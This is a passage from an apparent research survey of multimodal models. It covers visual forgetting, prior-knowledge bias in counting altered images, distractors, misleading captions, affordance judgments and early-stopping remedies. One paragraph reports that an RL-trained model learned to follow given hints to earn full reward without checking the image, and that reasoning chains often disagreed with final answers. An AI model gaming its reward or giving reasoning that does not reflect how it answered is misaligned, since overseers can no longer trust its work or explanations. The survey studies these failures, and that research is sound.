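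Shi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as they kept more of the old reasoning. They attribute the drop to the length of the text, but a longer excerpt also contains more false statements about the new picture, and eventually a complete answer to the old one. Padding the context with irrelevant text of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations.

The attention measurements are less clear than they seem. In the largest reasoning model, attention to the image rose about twice as much after a user's request as after the model's own sentence, but much of this difference arose because attention started lower before the user's request. Averaged over the four layers reported, attention was only about 19% higher after the user's request than after the model's own sentence, and in one layer the two levels were almost equal. Such a small difference seems unlikely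 to explain the gap between 34% and 85%.

A direct intervention gives better evidence that attention matters. Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image while Qwen3-VL-8B continued after the image swap. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the reasoning version and 7.9 for the ordinary one. This may have worked better than Tian and colleagues' attention reward because the new image contained information that the text lacked. Even so, the reasoning version reached only 54.8%, compared with 67.5% with a user's request.

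### What goes wrong after a correct answer

The swap test creates a conflict between text and image. Caldarella and colleagues looked at how conflicts and other errors arise naturally, in 4,842 chains of thought that reached a correct answer and then lost it. For each one, they found the last point at which the model would still have answered correctly. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared that point with the finished chain and labeled the main error in between. Averaging the five reasoning models equally gives these shares, in percent:

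| Benchmark | Visual errors | Logical errors | Calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 53 | 46 | 1 |
| MMStar | 52 | 42 | 6 |
| MathVision | 50 | 41 | 10 |
| VMCBench | 47 | 43 | 10 |
| MathVista | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| MathVerse | 28 | 58 | 15 |

In one reasoning chain, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall. It then wrote incorrectly that two bricks were missing on the right side. It added correctly using that false count and changed its answer to five.

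A mistake labeled "visual error" could be visual forgetting, where the model invents a detail instead of checking the picture, or it could come from a second look that was less accurate than the first. A model with slightly unreliable perception will sometimes misread the picture on its second or third look, so asking it to look more often could add mistakes.

The logical errors are easier to distinguish from forgetting. In a question about a food web, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, but later changed its answer to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase. The model could have caught this contradiction from the text alone, without looking at the diagram again. If all six benchmarks are weighted equally, logical errors are as common as visual ones, at about 45% each.

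### Detail lost in words

A chain of thought may also fail because it has to describe the image in words. For example, "the gap is slightly longer than the sedan" doesn't specify where the bumpers are, and "slightly" may be too vague to determine whether the sedan fits. The model could attend to the image throughout and still lose this detail whenever it reasons from its own description.

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues favor this explanation for their puzzles because models did much better with written descriptions than with the pictures, and changing the image resolution didn't remove the gap. But the researchers supplied those descriptions, so the result shows that the models can reason from good descriptions, but not whether they perceive the details in a picture and describe them badly or don't perceive them at all.

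Other results also fit both possibilities. *Caption This, Reason That* reports that advanced models are nearly perfect at identifying categories but well behind people on tasks that require spatial understanding or selective attention. Losing detail when putting the image into words could explain this pattern, since exact positions are harder to describe than categories, but so could a vision encoder that represents positions poorly.

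### Perception that was wrong from the start

Some models misread simple pictures even when they don't reason at length. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) contains 1,500 puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests, such as completing a sequence or finding the odd one out. It also includes simpler questions to locate the cause of each failure. Some ask for one visual fact, such as the number of red circles. Others give the necessary facts in words and ask the model to apply the puzzle's rule.

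The February 2026 version of the paper reports results for five models, none of them reasoning models. The models failed only on perception in 56% of cases, on both perception and reasoning in 43%, and only on reasoning in 1%. The paper concludes that perception is almost the entire problem.

The first half of the argument is well supported. When asked for single facts about the pictures, the models wrongly answered 74% of the questions about counts, 58% of those about positions and 31% of those about colors. Visual forgetting can't explain errors on such short questions.

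The 1% for reasoning is misleading, however. A failure counts as reasoning-only if the model answers every visual question correctly but gets the rule wrong. With error rates this high, a model will rarely get every visual question right. If a puzzle has three visual questions and the model has an independent 50% chance of answering each correctly, it will get all three right only 12.5% of the time.

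The models also failed the reasoning question in 44% of cases overall. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that most of these failures are perception errors carrying over into the reasoning. But the reasoning questions contain no image and state the facts correctly, so a misreading can't carry over. The results are better evidence that these models were weak at both perception and reasoning. The percentages are consistent with only about 55 failures per model.

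Wang, Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, they propose that models fail these puzzles mainly because they misperceive them. If so, some apparent reasoning failures on unfamiliar visual questions begin before the model starts writing, and neither shortening its reasoning nor showing it the image again would reliably fix them.

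### A more general instability

Text-only models also abandon correct answers, as Qwen3 did on a third of the AIME problems. This, along with the logical errors in visual reasoning chains, suggests that visual forgetting may be one case of a broader tendency to rely on generated text over the original problem.

Researchers could test this by adapting the image swap to text. They would let a model solve a written problem, change one number in the question, add "let me check the question again" and see whether the model notices. If models missed the new number as often as they missed the new picture, the main cause would be how they treat their own reasoning. If they usually caught it, models would have particular trouble with images.

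## How expectations and clutter override what the image shows

A model can also get a question wrong because it already knows the usual answer. Suppose a photograph shows a footballer whose shoes have an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three, and the model has to count them. Its chain of thought might run like this:

| Step in the chain | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The player is wearing Adidas shoes | The picture |
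| The Adidas logo has three stripes | Memory |
| The left shoe has three white stripes | Memory, though it reads like an observation |
| A second check confirms three | The chain's own text |

Every step would be correct for a real Adidas shoe. The third step causes the error here because it presents a remembered fact as something visible in the picture. Unlike visual forgetting, this error doesn't need a long chain of reasoning, since the expected number can replace the one in the picture as early as the first sentence.

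### Counting stripes, legs and chess pieces

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested models on 1,392 pictures, mostly of familiar things with one small change. Some animals have an extra leg, for example, and some chessboards lack a piece. The main tests used five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the full set, they averaged:

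| Domain | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 |
| Logos of cars and shoes | 6.1 |
| Flags | 9.3 |
| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 |
| Average | 17.05 |

About 76% of all answers matched the expected number or the well-known answer. The illusion questions raise the average accuracy to 17%, but they are yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50% on them. The other six domains average 11.4%. At least for animals, the altered pictures were clear enough that people who saw one for two seconds counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time.

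Of two models from mid-2025, GPT-5 did somewhat better, at 30.7%, and Grok-4 did about the same, at 17.7%. Much of GPT-5's lead came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, but it scored only 4.8% on animals. All these models are more than a year old, and at least one developer, the Qwen Team, has trained a model on counter-intuitive counting pictures, so current models may do much better.

### What the background contributes

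When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. Wrong answers that matched the models' expectations fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, while other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. On net, only about half of the drop in expected answers became correct counts and the rest became different miscounts, so the models were poor at counting as well as biased.

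In early trials, o4-mini could see and count four stripes when the altered logo was on a plain white background, so the researchers put the logos on athletes' shoes to make the task harder.

Another experiment suggests that a model's internal vectors can contain the correct count even when its answer is wrong. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The classifier was 95% accurate on the vision encoder's output and 89% accurate on the language model's last layer. The model itself answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals.

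The classifier may have detected traces of image editing instead of counting legs, since the five-legged pictures were probably the only edited ones. The model also distinguished four plain rectangles from five only 65.5% of the time, so it counted poorly even when there was no expected number.

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and asking them in a follow-up message to double-check raised it by only 2.7. After such a message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it could "clearly see" a rooster standing on two legs, although the rooster in the image had three. In Shi and colleagues' image-swap test, however, a user's request to look again restored most of the lost accuracy. Looking again helps when a model has been relying on its earlier text, but helps much less when the same expectation distorts every look.

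### Longer reasoning on altered pictures

For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. The mix of questions could explain part of the rise, because chess-piece questions probably take more reasoning than animal questions, and o3 and o4-mini each got more than 40% of the chess-piece questions right but less than 1% of the animal questions. With image tools, o4-mini took an average of 17 seconds on chess pieces and 10 on animals.

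The evidence for the decline is limited for the longest chains. That group contained 57 answers from Grok-4, 13 from o4-mini and one from o3.

Expected answers kept getting rarer as the chains grew, even where accuracy fell. On the four-striped shoe, a long chain might avoid the expected answer of three but then count a seam as a fifth stripe. Errors in the longest chains therefore seem to have a different cause from most failures on this benchmark.

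### Distracting objects

Other objects in a picture can also suggest a wrong answer. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?* with Idis, a set of more than 50,000 images. Each image has a main object from one of nine categories, such as bird, fish or vehicle, and the model must name its category.

The researchers used an image generator to add one to four distractors to each picture. In a picture of a bird, an aligned distractor is something associated with birds, such as a nest. An irrelevant distractor, such as an umbrella, isn't associated with any of the nine categories. A conflicting one, such as a tire, is associated with a different category.

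Four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters became less accurate as visual distractors were added, and conflicting distractors lowered accuracy the most. The length of the reasoning changed by less than 10%, rising slightly in two models and falling slightly in the other two. By contrast, earlier work on text models had found that irrelevant text made reasoning both longer and less accurate.

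Image size complicates this comparison, because the pictures without distractors were 224 pixels square and those with distractors were 1,024. Larger images led to shorter chains in a separate test, so the size difference could hide some lengthening caused by distractors. However, pictures with one to four distractors were all the same size, and Qwen3-VL's chains still shrank from an average of 397 tokens with one distractor to 361 with four.

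Within every condition, accuracy was lower when the reasoning chains were longer. Bae and colleagues say this doesn't show that length caused the errors, because they didn't set the length of the chains.

### Counting the details in a chain

To explain how accuracy can fall while length stays the same, Bae and colleagues had a language model list every visual detail mentioned in each chain and assign it to the target or to a distractor. They conjecture that the answer largely follows whichever object has more details in the chain, and that larger and more numerous objects attract more details. Two of their examples show how the tally works:

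| Correct answer | Details of the target | Details of the distractors | Distractor share | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | flower, insect | bone-shaped toy, dog bed, metal food bowl, tennis ball | 4 of 6 (67%) | Dog |
| Musical instrument | instrument, ceramic object | fishing rod, fishing, fish-shaped ornament | 3 of 5 (60%) | Fish |

If the first chain had instead mentioned four details of the insect and two of the dog's things, it would have been just as long, but with a distractor share of 33%. Qwen3-VL answered correctly more than 97% of the time when the share was below 20%, and almost never when it was above 50%.

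The method itself partly produces this relationship. The tally includes category names such as "dog", so a model that has already chosen "dog" will raise the dog count as it justifies that answer. The counts may therefore result from the decision as well as contribute to it.

The evidence that distractor size matters is better, because the researchers controlled it directly in a second set of images. Widening a distractor from 25% to 45% of the image lowered accuracy modestly, by 1.6 to 4.6 points depending on the model.

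Some of the wrong answers are also defensible. One picture shows a tire beside a ray (a flat-bodied fish). Qwen3-VL noted that the tire was more prominent and answered "vehicle". The question asks for the "main object", and a large tire is a reasonable candidate.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is an older test that avoids this ambiguity by asking whether the bird in a picture is a waterbird or a landbird. In the conflicting pictures, a waterbird appears over land or a landbird over water. Bae and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, then added the instruction "Think step by step based on the foreground bird's attributes." Accuracy on the conflicting pictures, in percent, was:

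| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 60.9 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 85.1 | 80.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and R1-OneVision | 81.4 | 63.0 | 66.3 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 9.2 points, and the instruction recovered 2.8 of them. On pictures where the background matched the bird, reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

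The first and last rows compare separately trained models, so differences in training could explain part of those losses. For Intern-S1-mini and GLM-4.1V, the researchers only turned reasoning on or off, and both lost a little over four points.

In one reasoning chain, for example, Qwen3-VL noticed that the bird was flying over yellow flowers, probably goldenrod, and treated the field as evidence for a landbird. It also considered a kind of shorebird, but based its answer on the field. With the instruction, it looked at the long, narrow wings and pointed beak and answered correctly. Using habitat as a clue makes sense for ordinary photographs, which is probably why the habit is hard to remove.

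The instruction shortened the reasoning chains of three models, but Intern-S1-mini's chains on the conflicting pictures grew from 673 to 712 tokens. Its accuracy still rose by two points, so the content of its reasoning seems to have mattered more than the length.

### Explaining visual illusions

In an optical illusion, the obvious reading of a picture is wrong, so a second thought ought to help. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 real photographs of illusions and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. One shows a van with a gray convertible painted on its side, and the question is whether a real convertible is there. Turning on thinking changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

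| Model | Detecting what is there | Describing the picture | Explaining the illusion | Choosing the cause from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.6 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +3.7 | +2.7 | +4.2 | +2.7 |
| Seed 2.0 | +4.3 | +2.7 | +9.4 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.6V (106B) | +4.9 | +3.8 | +4.2 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | −3.3 | +2.6 | +4.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | −3.6 | +2.3 | +9.1 | −5.5 |
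| Qwen3.6 (27B) | −1.2 | +1.9 | +8.3 | −5.2 |

Thinking helped the three closed models on every type of question. It made the three Qwen models worse at detection and all four open models worse at choosing the cause from a list. Only the open models did better on the list questions without thinking, though Zhao, Lyu and colleagues conclude that this is true of models in general.

The open models got better at explaining illusions but worse at picking the cause. The grading may partly explain this difference. A written explanation counts as correct if any cause it offers matches the reference, so a model that thinks longer and suggests more causes is more likely to pass.

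In one example, Qwen3.6 with thinking gave a sophisticated but wrong explanation of an illusion, which led it to answer a detection question incorrectly. Elaborate reasoning can therefore support a misreading, but a single example can't show how often that happens.

### Misleading text

Text supplied with an image can also override what the image shows. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mostly on questions about spatial relations. They added a false caption to the question in one test and wrote a false opening for the model's chain of thought in another. For the parking question, either might state that the gap is too short for the vehicle.

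Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. Adding a doubt, such as "But I think", after the false opening recovered part of the loss. For two of the models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the false opening pushed the probability of the correct answer close to zero, and the added doubt restored much of it. The models could evidently still reach the correct answer but followed the text they were given.

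Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy. They often detected that the caption contradicted the picture but sometimes tried to reconcile the two. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the false caption.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues also checked whether each chain's conclusion matched the final answer. After a false opening, many correct answers followed chains that supported a different answer. The open models that best resisted the false text also had the most mismatches between chain and answer. A model can stay accurate by ignoring its own chain, but then the chain is a poor guide to how it reached the answer.

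The same tension developed during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, mainly rewarding correct final answers. Rewarding only the answer does not keep the reasoning chain consistent with it, and agreement between the two generally fell as accuracy rose, even on ordinary questions without false text.

The researchers tried two remedies. Including true and false captions in training made the model much more resistant to false captions, but it helped less with false openings and didn't stop the loss of consistency between the chain and the answer. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and consistent with the chain restored that consistency. But when the researchers combined the two remedies, the model learned to follow the hints that were true, which earned the full reward without checking the picture.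 The results also varied considerably between random seeds, sometimes by more than between training sets, so the comparisons are tentative.

### When length is not the cause

Another test by Bae and colleagues suggests that a long reasoning chain can accompany an error without causing it. They gave Qwen3-VL the same images at different resolutions. At low resolution, the model wrote longer chains and was less accurate. Poor visual information probably caused both, in which case shortening the chain wouldn't restore the missing detail.

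In the second test, the researchers told a model that it could use up to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 reasoning tokens. They judged this a failed attempt to control length, because all three limits produced reasoning chains of similar length. These chains were much longer than those the model wrote without a limit, but accuracy was nearly the same, so longer reasoning by itself did little harm on these images.

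Removing the reasoning didn't reliably help either. When Zhao, Shah and colleagues suppressed it in their five open models, accuracy on ordinary questions rose in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. On the altered pictures of Vo and colleagues, GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, gave the expected wrong answer about as often as o3 did (77% and 75%). o3 wrote no reasoning tokens for 36% of the questions.

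A long chain can therefore end in a wrong answer for reasons other than its length. In the imagined chain about the four-striped shoe, the model would answer "three" wherever a tester interrupted it. That isn't overthinking, because the extra reasoning didn't move the model away from a correct answer.

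## Errors about what fits, what can be reached and what an object can do

A gap between two parked cars may fit a hatchback but not a delivery van, so whether a driver can park there depends on both the vehicle and the space. Psychologists call this kind of possibility an affordance, meaning something a particular agent can do with an object or place.

The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist James J. Gibson. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". His examples tie each affordance to a body. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so a bench can be a seat for one but not the other. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, so judging whether a cube is graspable requires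 comparing its size with the hand's.

Gibson was not always clear about whether an affordance belongs to the object or is a relation between object and animal, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers still disagree, but on either view, what an object affords depends on the agent. In the first published experiment on affordances, from 1984, people judged whether they could climb stairs of different heights. Their judgments were correct and varied with the length of their legs.

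Gibson's followers hold that people perceive affordances, the actions an object makes possible, without a series of inferences, although many cognitive scientists disagree. If Gibson's followers are right, a model's chain of thought has to work out in steps what people simply see.

### Four judgments in one parking question

Suppose the sedan beside the gap is 4.7 m long and spans 150 pixels, while the gap, at the same distance, spans 160. The gap is then 160/150 × 4.7, or about 5.0 m. The waiting vehicle spans 165 pixels, more than the gap, but the vehicle is 19% closer to the camera. At the gap's distance it would span about 134 pixels, so it is about 4.2 m long. If the driver needs 0.6 m of room to maneuver, the vehicle needs 4.8 m in total and fits.

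A mistake in any one of four judgments would change the answer to "no":

| Judgment | Correct reading | Possible error | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The vehicle is a hatchback, 4.2 m long | Takes it for a station wagon, 4.8 m long | Needs 5.4 m, has 5.0 m |
| Size | The gap is slightly longer than the sedan | Sees the gap as 145 pixels wide | Needs 4.8 m, has 4.5 m |
| Depth | The vehicle is closer to the camera than the gap | Treats them as equally far away | Needs 5.8 m, has 5.0 m |
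| The agent's abilities | The driver needs 0.6 m to maneuver | Assumes 1 m | Needs 5.2 m, has 5.0 m |

Forgetting the maneuvering room would cause no error here, but it would lead a model to conclude wrongly that a 4.6 m car fits. Extra reasoning could plausibly catch that mistake, because it concerns how driving works. But the model reads size and depth from the picture, and it can't improve those readings by writing more unless it also looks at the picture again.

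### Size and depth errors on everyday scenes

Two of the eleven subdomains in HSS deal with these judgments. "Affordance and feasibility" has 41 tasks, about whether objects or agents are physically compatible with their surroundings, and "spatial reachability" has 27, about where an agent or object can extend to. Guo and colleagues found that two causes account for most of the failures, in percent:

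| Cause | Affordance | Reachability | All subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging size, distance or fit | 62 | 56 | 12 |
| Reading overlap in the picture as alignment in space | 22 | 14 | 9 |
| Missing the decisive cue | 5 | 6 | 21 |

In one reachability task, models had to count the white-haired people who could touch a light pole without moving. GPT-6 Astra gave the answer as one, counting the man immediately to the left of the pole, but the reference answer is zero because everyone is too far away. A person who appears next to the pole in the image may be standing well in front of it or behind it. The models still made this kind of depth error when they could crop and enlarge the image.

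The label for size and fit covers more than measurement. In another task, the model had to judge whether two more books would fit on a shelf in front of a separator. GPT-6 Astra said no, because the last book was almost against the separator. The reference answer is yes, because someone could push the leaning books upright and make room. The model may have judged the visible space correctly but overlooked that a person could move the books. None of the eleven causes is specifically for mistakes about what an agent can do, so the 62% probably includes some of them.

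Not every task in the affordance group concerns an affordance, either. One is to determine whether the actors in white costumes are touching any of the others, which depends on where people are rather than what they could do.

### More effort on the same questions

The effect of reasoning effort differs between the two subdomains and between models. These are the accuracies in percent, from one attempt per task:

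| Model and subdomain | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, affordance | 39 | 41 | 44 | 49 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reachability | 22 | 22 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, affordance | 41 | 54 | 41 | 56 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reachability | 59 | 63 | 56 | 59 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, affordance | 32 | 34 | 34 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reachability | 41 | 41 | 52 | – | – |

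GPT-6 Astra's affordance score rose with each increase in reasoning effort, which looks like a real benefit, though the total gain was only seven correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five correct answers, then lost five at high effort and gained six at xhigh. Chance is the likelier explanation for this pattern, since it is hard to see why high effort would hurt and xhigh would help. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained three correct answers on reachability.

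The difference between the two leading models on reachability is harder to dismiss because it appeared in every run. GPT-6 Astra got six or seven of the 27 questions right in each of its five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 15 to 17 right in each of its four. Yet GPT-6 Astra does better overall on questions about physical space. It seems to misjudge reach in a consistent way that more reasoning doesn't correct, although Guo and colleagues don't investigate why.

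The type of error also doesn't predict whether effort will help. Errors about size and fit dominate in both subdomains, but GPT-6 Astra improved in one and stayed about the same in the other.

### Whether models notice what would give the scale

In the parking example, the model needed to use the sedan as a size reference. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether models find such references on their own. A typical question in their benchmark, V-IRD, asks how tall a bottle is without mentioning the ID card in the background. ID cards have a standard size, so a model that notices the card can use it to work out the bottle's height.

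The models recognized the reference objects almost perfectly, and the closed models knew the relevant facts about them, such as their dimensions, 96% of the time. But when the question named only the target, GPT-5.2 came within 10% of the true value on 27% of the length questions, compared with 60% for people.

The researchers had six models write out their steps for ten cluttered pictures to find where the reasoning failed. They sorted the failures into three stages and averaged each stage's share across models. The models never mentioned the useful cue in 75.82% of failures, mentioned it but didn't use it in 14.42%, and used it but then miscalculated in 9.76%.

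These figures look more precise than they are because they rest on few failures. The six models failed 50 times in total, and 39 of those failures were of the first type. For Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the six, three of its five failures were of that type. A model can also notice a cue without writing it down, so the reasoning chains may overstate how often models missed the cue.

A follow-up experiment makes it less certain that models fail because they overlook the cue, since hints about the cue should then help. Huang and colleagues added progressively stronger hints, from naming the object to supplying its measurements. The medium-sized models improved, but the small ones barely changed and the large ones stagnated or got worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the hints conflicted with the large models' priors. That is possible, but it would mean that overlooking the cue was not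 those models' only problem. The experiment used only ten pictures, so the differences may also be noise.

Missed cues are rare among the affordance failures in HSS, which seems to contradict this study, but the two sets of labels may partly describe the same mistakes. For example, a model that ignores the sedan and guesses the length of the gap has missed a cue, but a judge who sees only its final answer will record a size error.

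### What objects can do and what gets in the way

Robots need to judge what fits, what they can reach and what an object can do before they act. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tested three kinds of knowledge separately. Properties are features of an object, such as its weight or hardness. Affordances are actions it allows, such as grasping or stacking. Constraints are conditions that block an action, as when a plate is upside down and can't hold food.

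The affordance questions differ considerably from Gibson's idea, because their answers don't depend on who is using the object. An annotator listed the three most typical uses for each of 115 classes of object. A chair, for example, is for sitting on, climbing on and putting things on. A model could learn such a list from text, but the models rarely named all the listed uses, and the best of them named at least one only 40.9% of the time.

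The constraint questions are closer to the parking problem because they concern a particular scene. In the simulated scenes, for example, a block may support another block, or an obstacle may stand in the robot's way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took all three tests with and without its thinking mode:

| Test | Best model (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
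| Properties | 49.4 | 38.9 | 23.1 |
| At least one listed affordance | 40.9 | 24.4 | 9.4 |
| Constraints in simulated scenes | 30.8 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

Thinking lowered the model's accuracy on all twelve sets of property questions, by 16 points on average, but this may not mean that reasoning did harm. The questions usually had three to five options, so guessing would score at least 20%, yet the thinking version scored 9% on density. A model that does worse than guessing is probably giving answers that the grading doesn't accept. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on color in web photographs but 50% on color in pictures from a robot's cameras.

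The drop on affordances is also weaker than it looks. Most of it comes from adhesives and musical instruments, where every model scored either 0% or 100%, which suggests that each category contained only one object.

The constraint results are also inconsistent. Gundawar and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strongest model in simulation, at 25.8%, but Qwen 3's twelve simulated scores average 30.8%. The paper lists Qwen 3's overall average as 3.3%. The general finding that these models handled constraints badly still holds, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the details are too unreliable to show how thinking affected their performance.

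### Describing what a person could do in a scene

*The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 2,043 people on 15 tasks. The models and people described the same set of 40 unpublished photographs, though each person wrote only about three descriptions on average. Three tasks concerned affordances: listing possible actions, telling a blind person how to walk through the scene, and saying where one might sit. The others covered general knowledge, sensory experience, emotional responses and predictions.

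Many of these tasks have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely the models' descriptions resembled people's. Software turned each description into a vector, and they calculated

HCD = (*d* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*).

Human-calibrated cosine distance (HCD) places *d*, the typical distance between a model's descriptions and people's, on a scale where *L* is 0 and *U* is 1. *L* is the distance between one person's description and the average of the others for the same picture. *U* is the 95th percentile of the distance between a description of one picture and the average description of another. If *L* is 0.2, *U* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.3, then HCD is 0.2. A score of 0 means the model is as close to people as they are to one another, and a score above 1 means it might as well be describing a different picture.

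Higher scores mean less human-like descriptions, and the models' affordance descriptions scored 0.18 above the average for the other four groups. Better prompts lowered scores by 0.27 for sensory tasks, 0.23 for emotional tasks and 0.18 for predictions, but had no detectable effect on affordance scores.

Rosenberg and colleagues also report that newer models are not improving on affordances, but their evidence is too weak to establish this. The estimated improvement was about half that for sensory and emotional tasks, and its confidence interval ran from −0.002 to 0.06, which is consistent with either no progress or as much progress as on the other tasks. The study includes no model from 2026.

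HCD measures how closely a model's answers match people's, not whether they are correct. If most people in a cathedral would sit on the wooden chairs and a model suggests the altar steps, its score gets worse, even though an adult could sit on either. The models also wrote about four times as many words as people did, but their answers were similarly long on every type of task, so length alone can't explain why affordances stood out.

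The scaling can also distort comparisons between tasks. In the example above, if *U* were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the same distance would give a score of 0.5. A model will therefore look worse on a task where people say similar things about every picture.

### Whether a model needs a body

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that photographs and captions can't fully teach affordances, and that a learner may need to move through a three-dimensional world. They cite evidence that infants, and children who gained their sight late, use their own movement to learn where one object ends and another begins. To test whether poor vision could explain the deficit, they replaced the photographs with detailed spatial descriptions for six models. The models' average HCD on the walking and sitting tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.22, while people given the same text scored 0.11.

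They conclude that the errors don't come from the part of the model that processes the image. The experiment suggests that the models make poor use of a good spatial description, but it doesn't show that they can extract one from a photograph, so they could have both problems. The models did better, mainly on the sitting task, when they were told that they were standing where the camera was, which suggests that some of the difficulty is in adopting a viewpoint.

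A second explanation is that people seldom write down what everyone can see. WikiHow guides address the reader as "you" far more often than the two collections of image captions the researchers examined do. But language models also learn from ordinary text, which includes plenty of instructions. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that sparse captions are the whole cause.

Lack of bodily experience can't by itself explain why only the affordance deficit resisted prompting. The models have no more experience of smell or temperature than of walking. In the same study, they did almost as badly on sensory tasks as on affordance tasks with the original prompts, but better prompts and newer releases improved their sensory results.

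Some spatial skill can also come from a different kind of training on images. *GEM* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL models to generate depth information raised their scores on two difficult spatial benchmarks by roughly 10%. The resulting robot models also handled objects better than the alternatives tested. This shows that a model without a body can learn something useful that ordinary pictures and captions had left out, though it doesn't settle whether human-like judgments require a body.

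### Robot models that benefit from thinking

Models trained for robotics are the clearest cases where more reasoning helps with physical scenes. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google's report on its robot models, found that one of them, GR-ER 1.5, became more accurate in every category of task across 15 benchmarks as its thinking budget grew. Accuracy rose more on questions about images and videos than on pointing tasks, which is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps little when the answer is a location.

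The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, changed relatively little with extra reasoning on the same tests. The developer made this comparison, and the two models may differ in several ways. Still, it suggests that extra reasoning about physical scenes helps a model more if it has been trained on such scenes. That would also fit the poor transfer from mathematics to spatial questions.

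*VLA-Thinker* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot arm and can reason and zoom in on the image before it acts. Compared with a similar model that doesn't reason, its success rate was 7.1% higher on spatial tasks, 3.7% higher on object tasks and 4.6% higher on goal tasks, but it took 19% longer. The zooming may account for some of the gain. The model inherits its backbone's tendency to hallucinate, so if its chain of thought misstates where an object is, the arm may reach for the wrong place.

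## Remedies that shorten, stop or skip the reasoning

Stopping a reasoning chain at its first correct answer requires already knowing that answer, so practical methods need another signal. One method ends the chain once the model's answer stops changing. Another has the model decide at the start whether to reason, and a third trains it to choose among answer formats of different lengths. All three make responses much shorter but usually have little effect on accuracy.

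### Stopping when the answer settles

The first design needs no training:

1. After each step of the chain, force the model to answer from the reasoning so far.
2. Compare that answer with the ones after the preceding steps.
3. If the last K answers are all the same, stop and return that answer. Otherwise, let the model write another step.

The chains below count the seven parked cars in the earlier street scene. The first, already shown, reached seven but ended on six. In the second, the model classifies the van as not a car at step 3, recounts without it at step 4, and finds at step 5 that the question includes vans.

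| Steps kept | Forced answer, first chain | Forced answer, second chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 (stops here if K = 2) | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 (stops here if K = 2) |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |

With K = 2, the rule stops the first chain while its answer is still correct, but it also stops the second before it can correct its mistake. With K = 5, both chains run to the end, so the first gives a wrong answer and the second gives the right one. The rule only detects whether an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. On the image of the four-striped shoe, it would stop early at the wrong answer, "three".

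Caldarella and colleagues tried the rule on their visual reasoning models:

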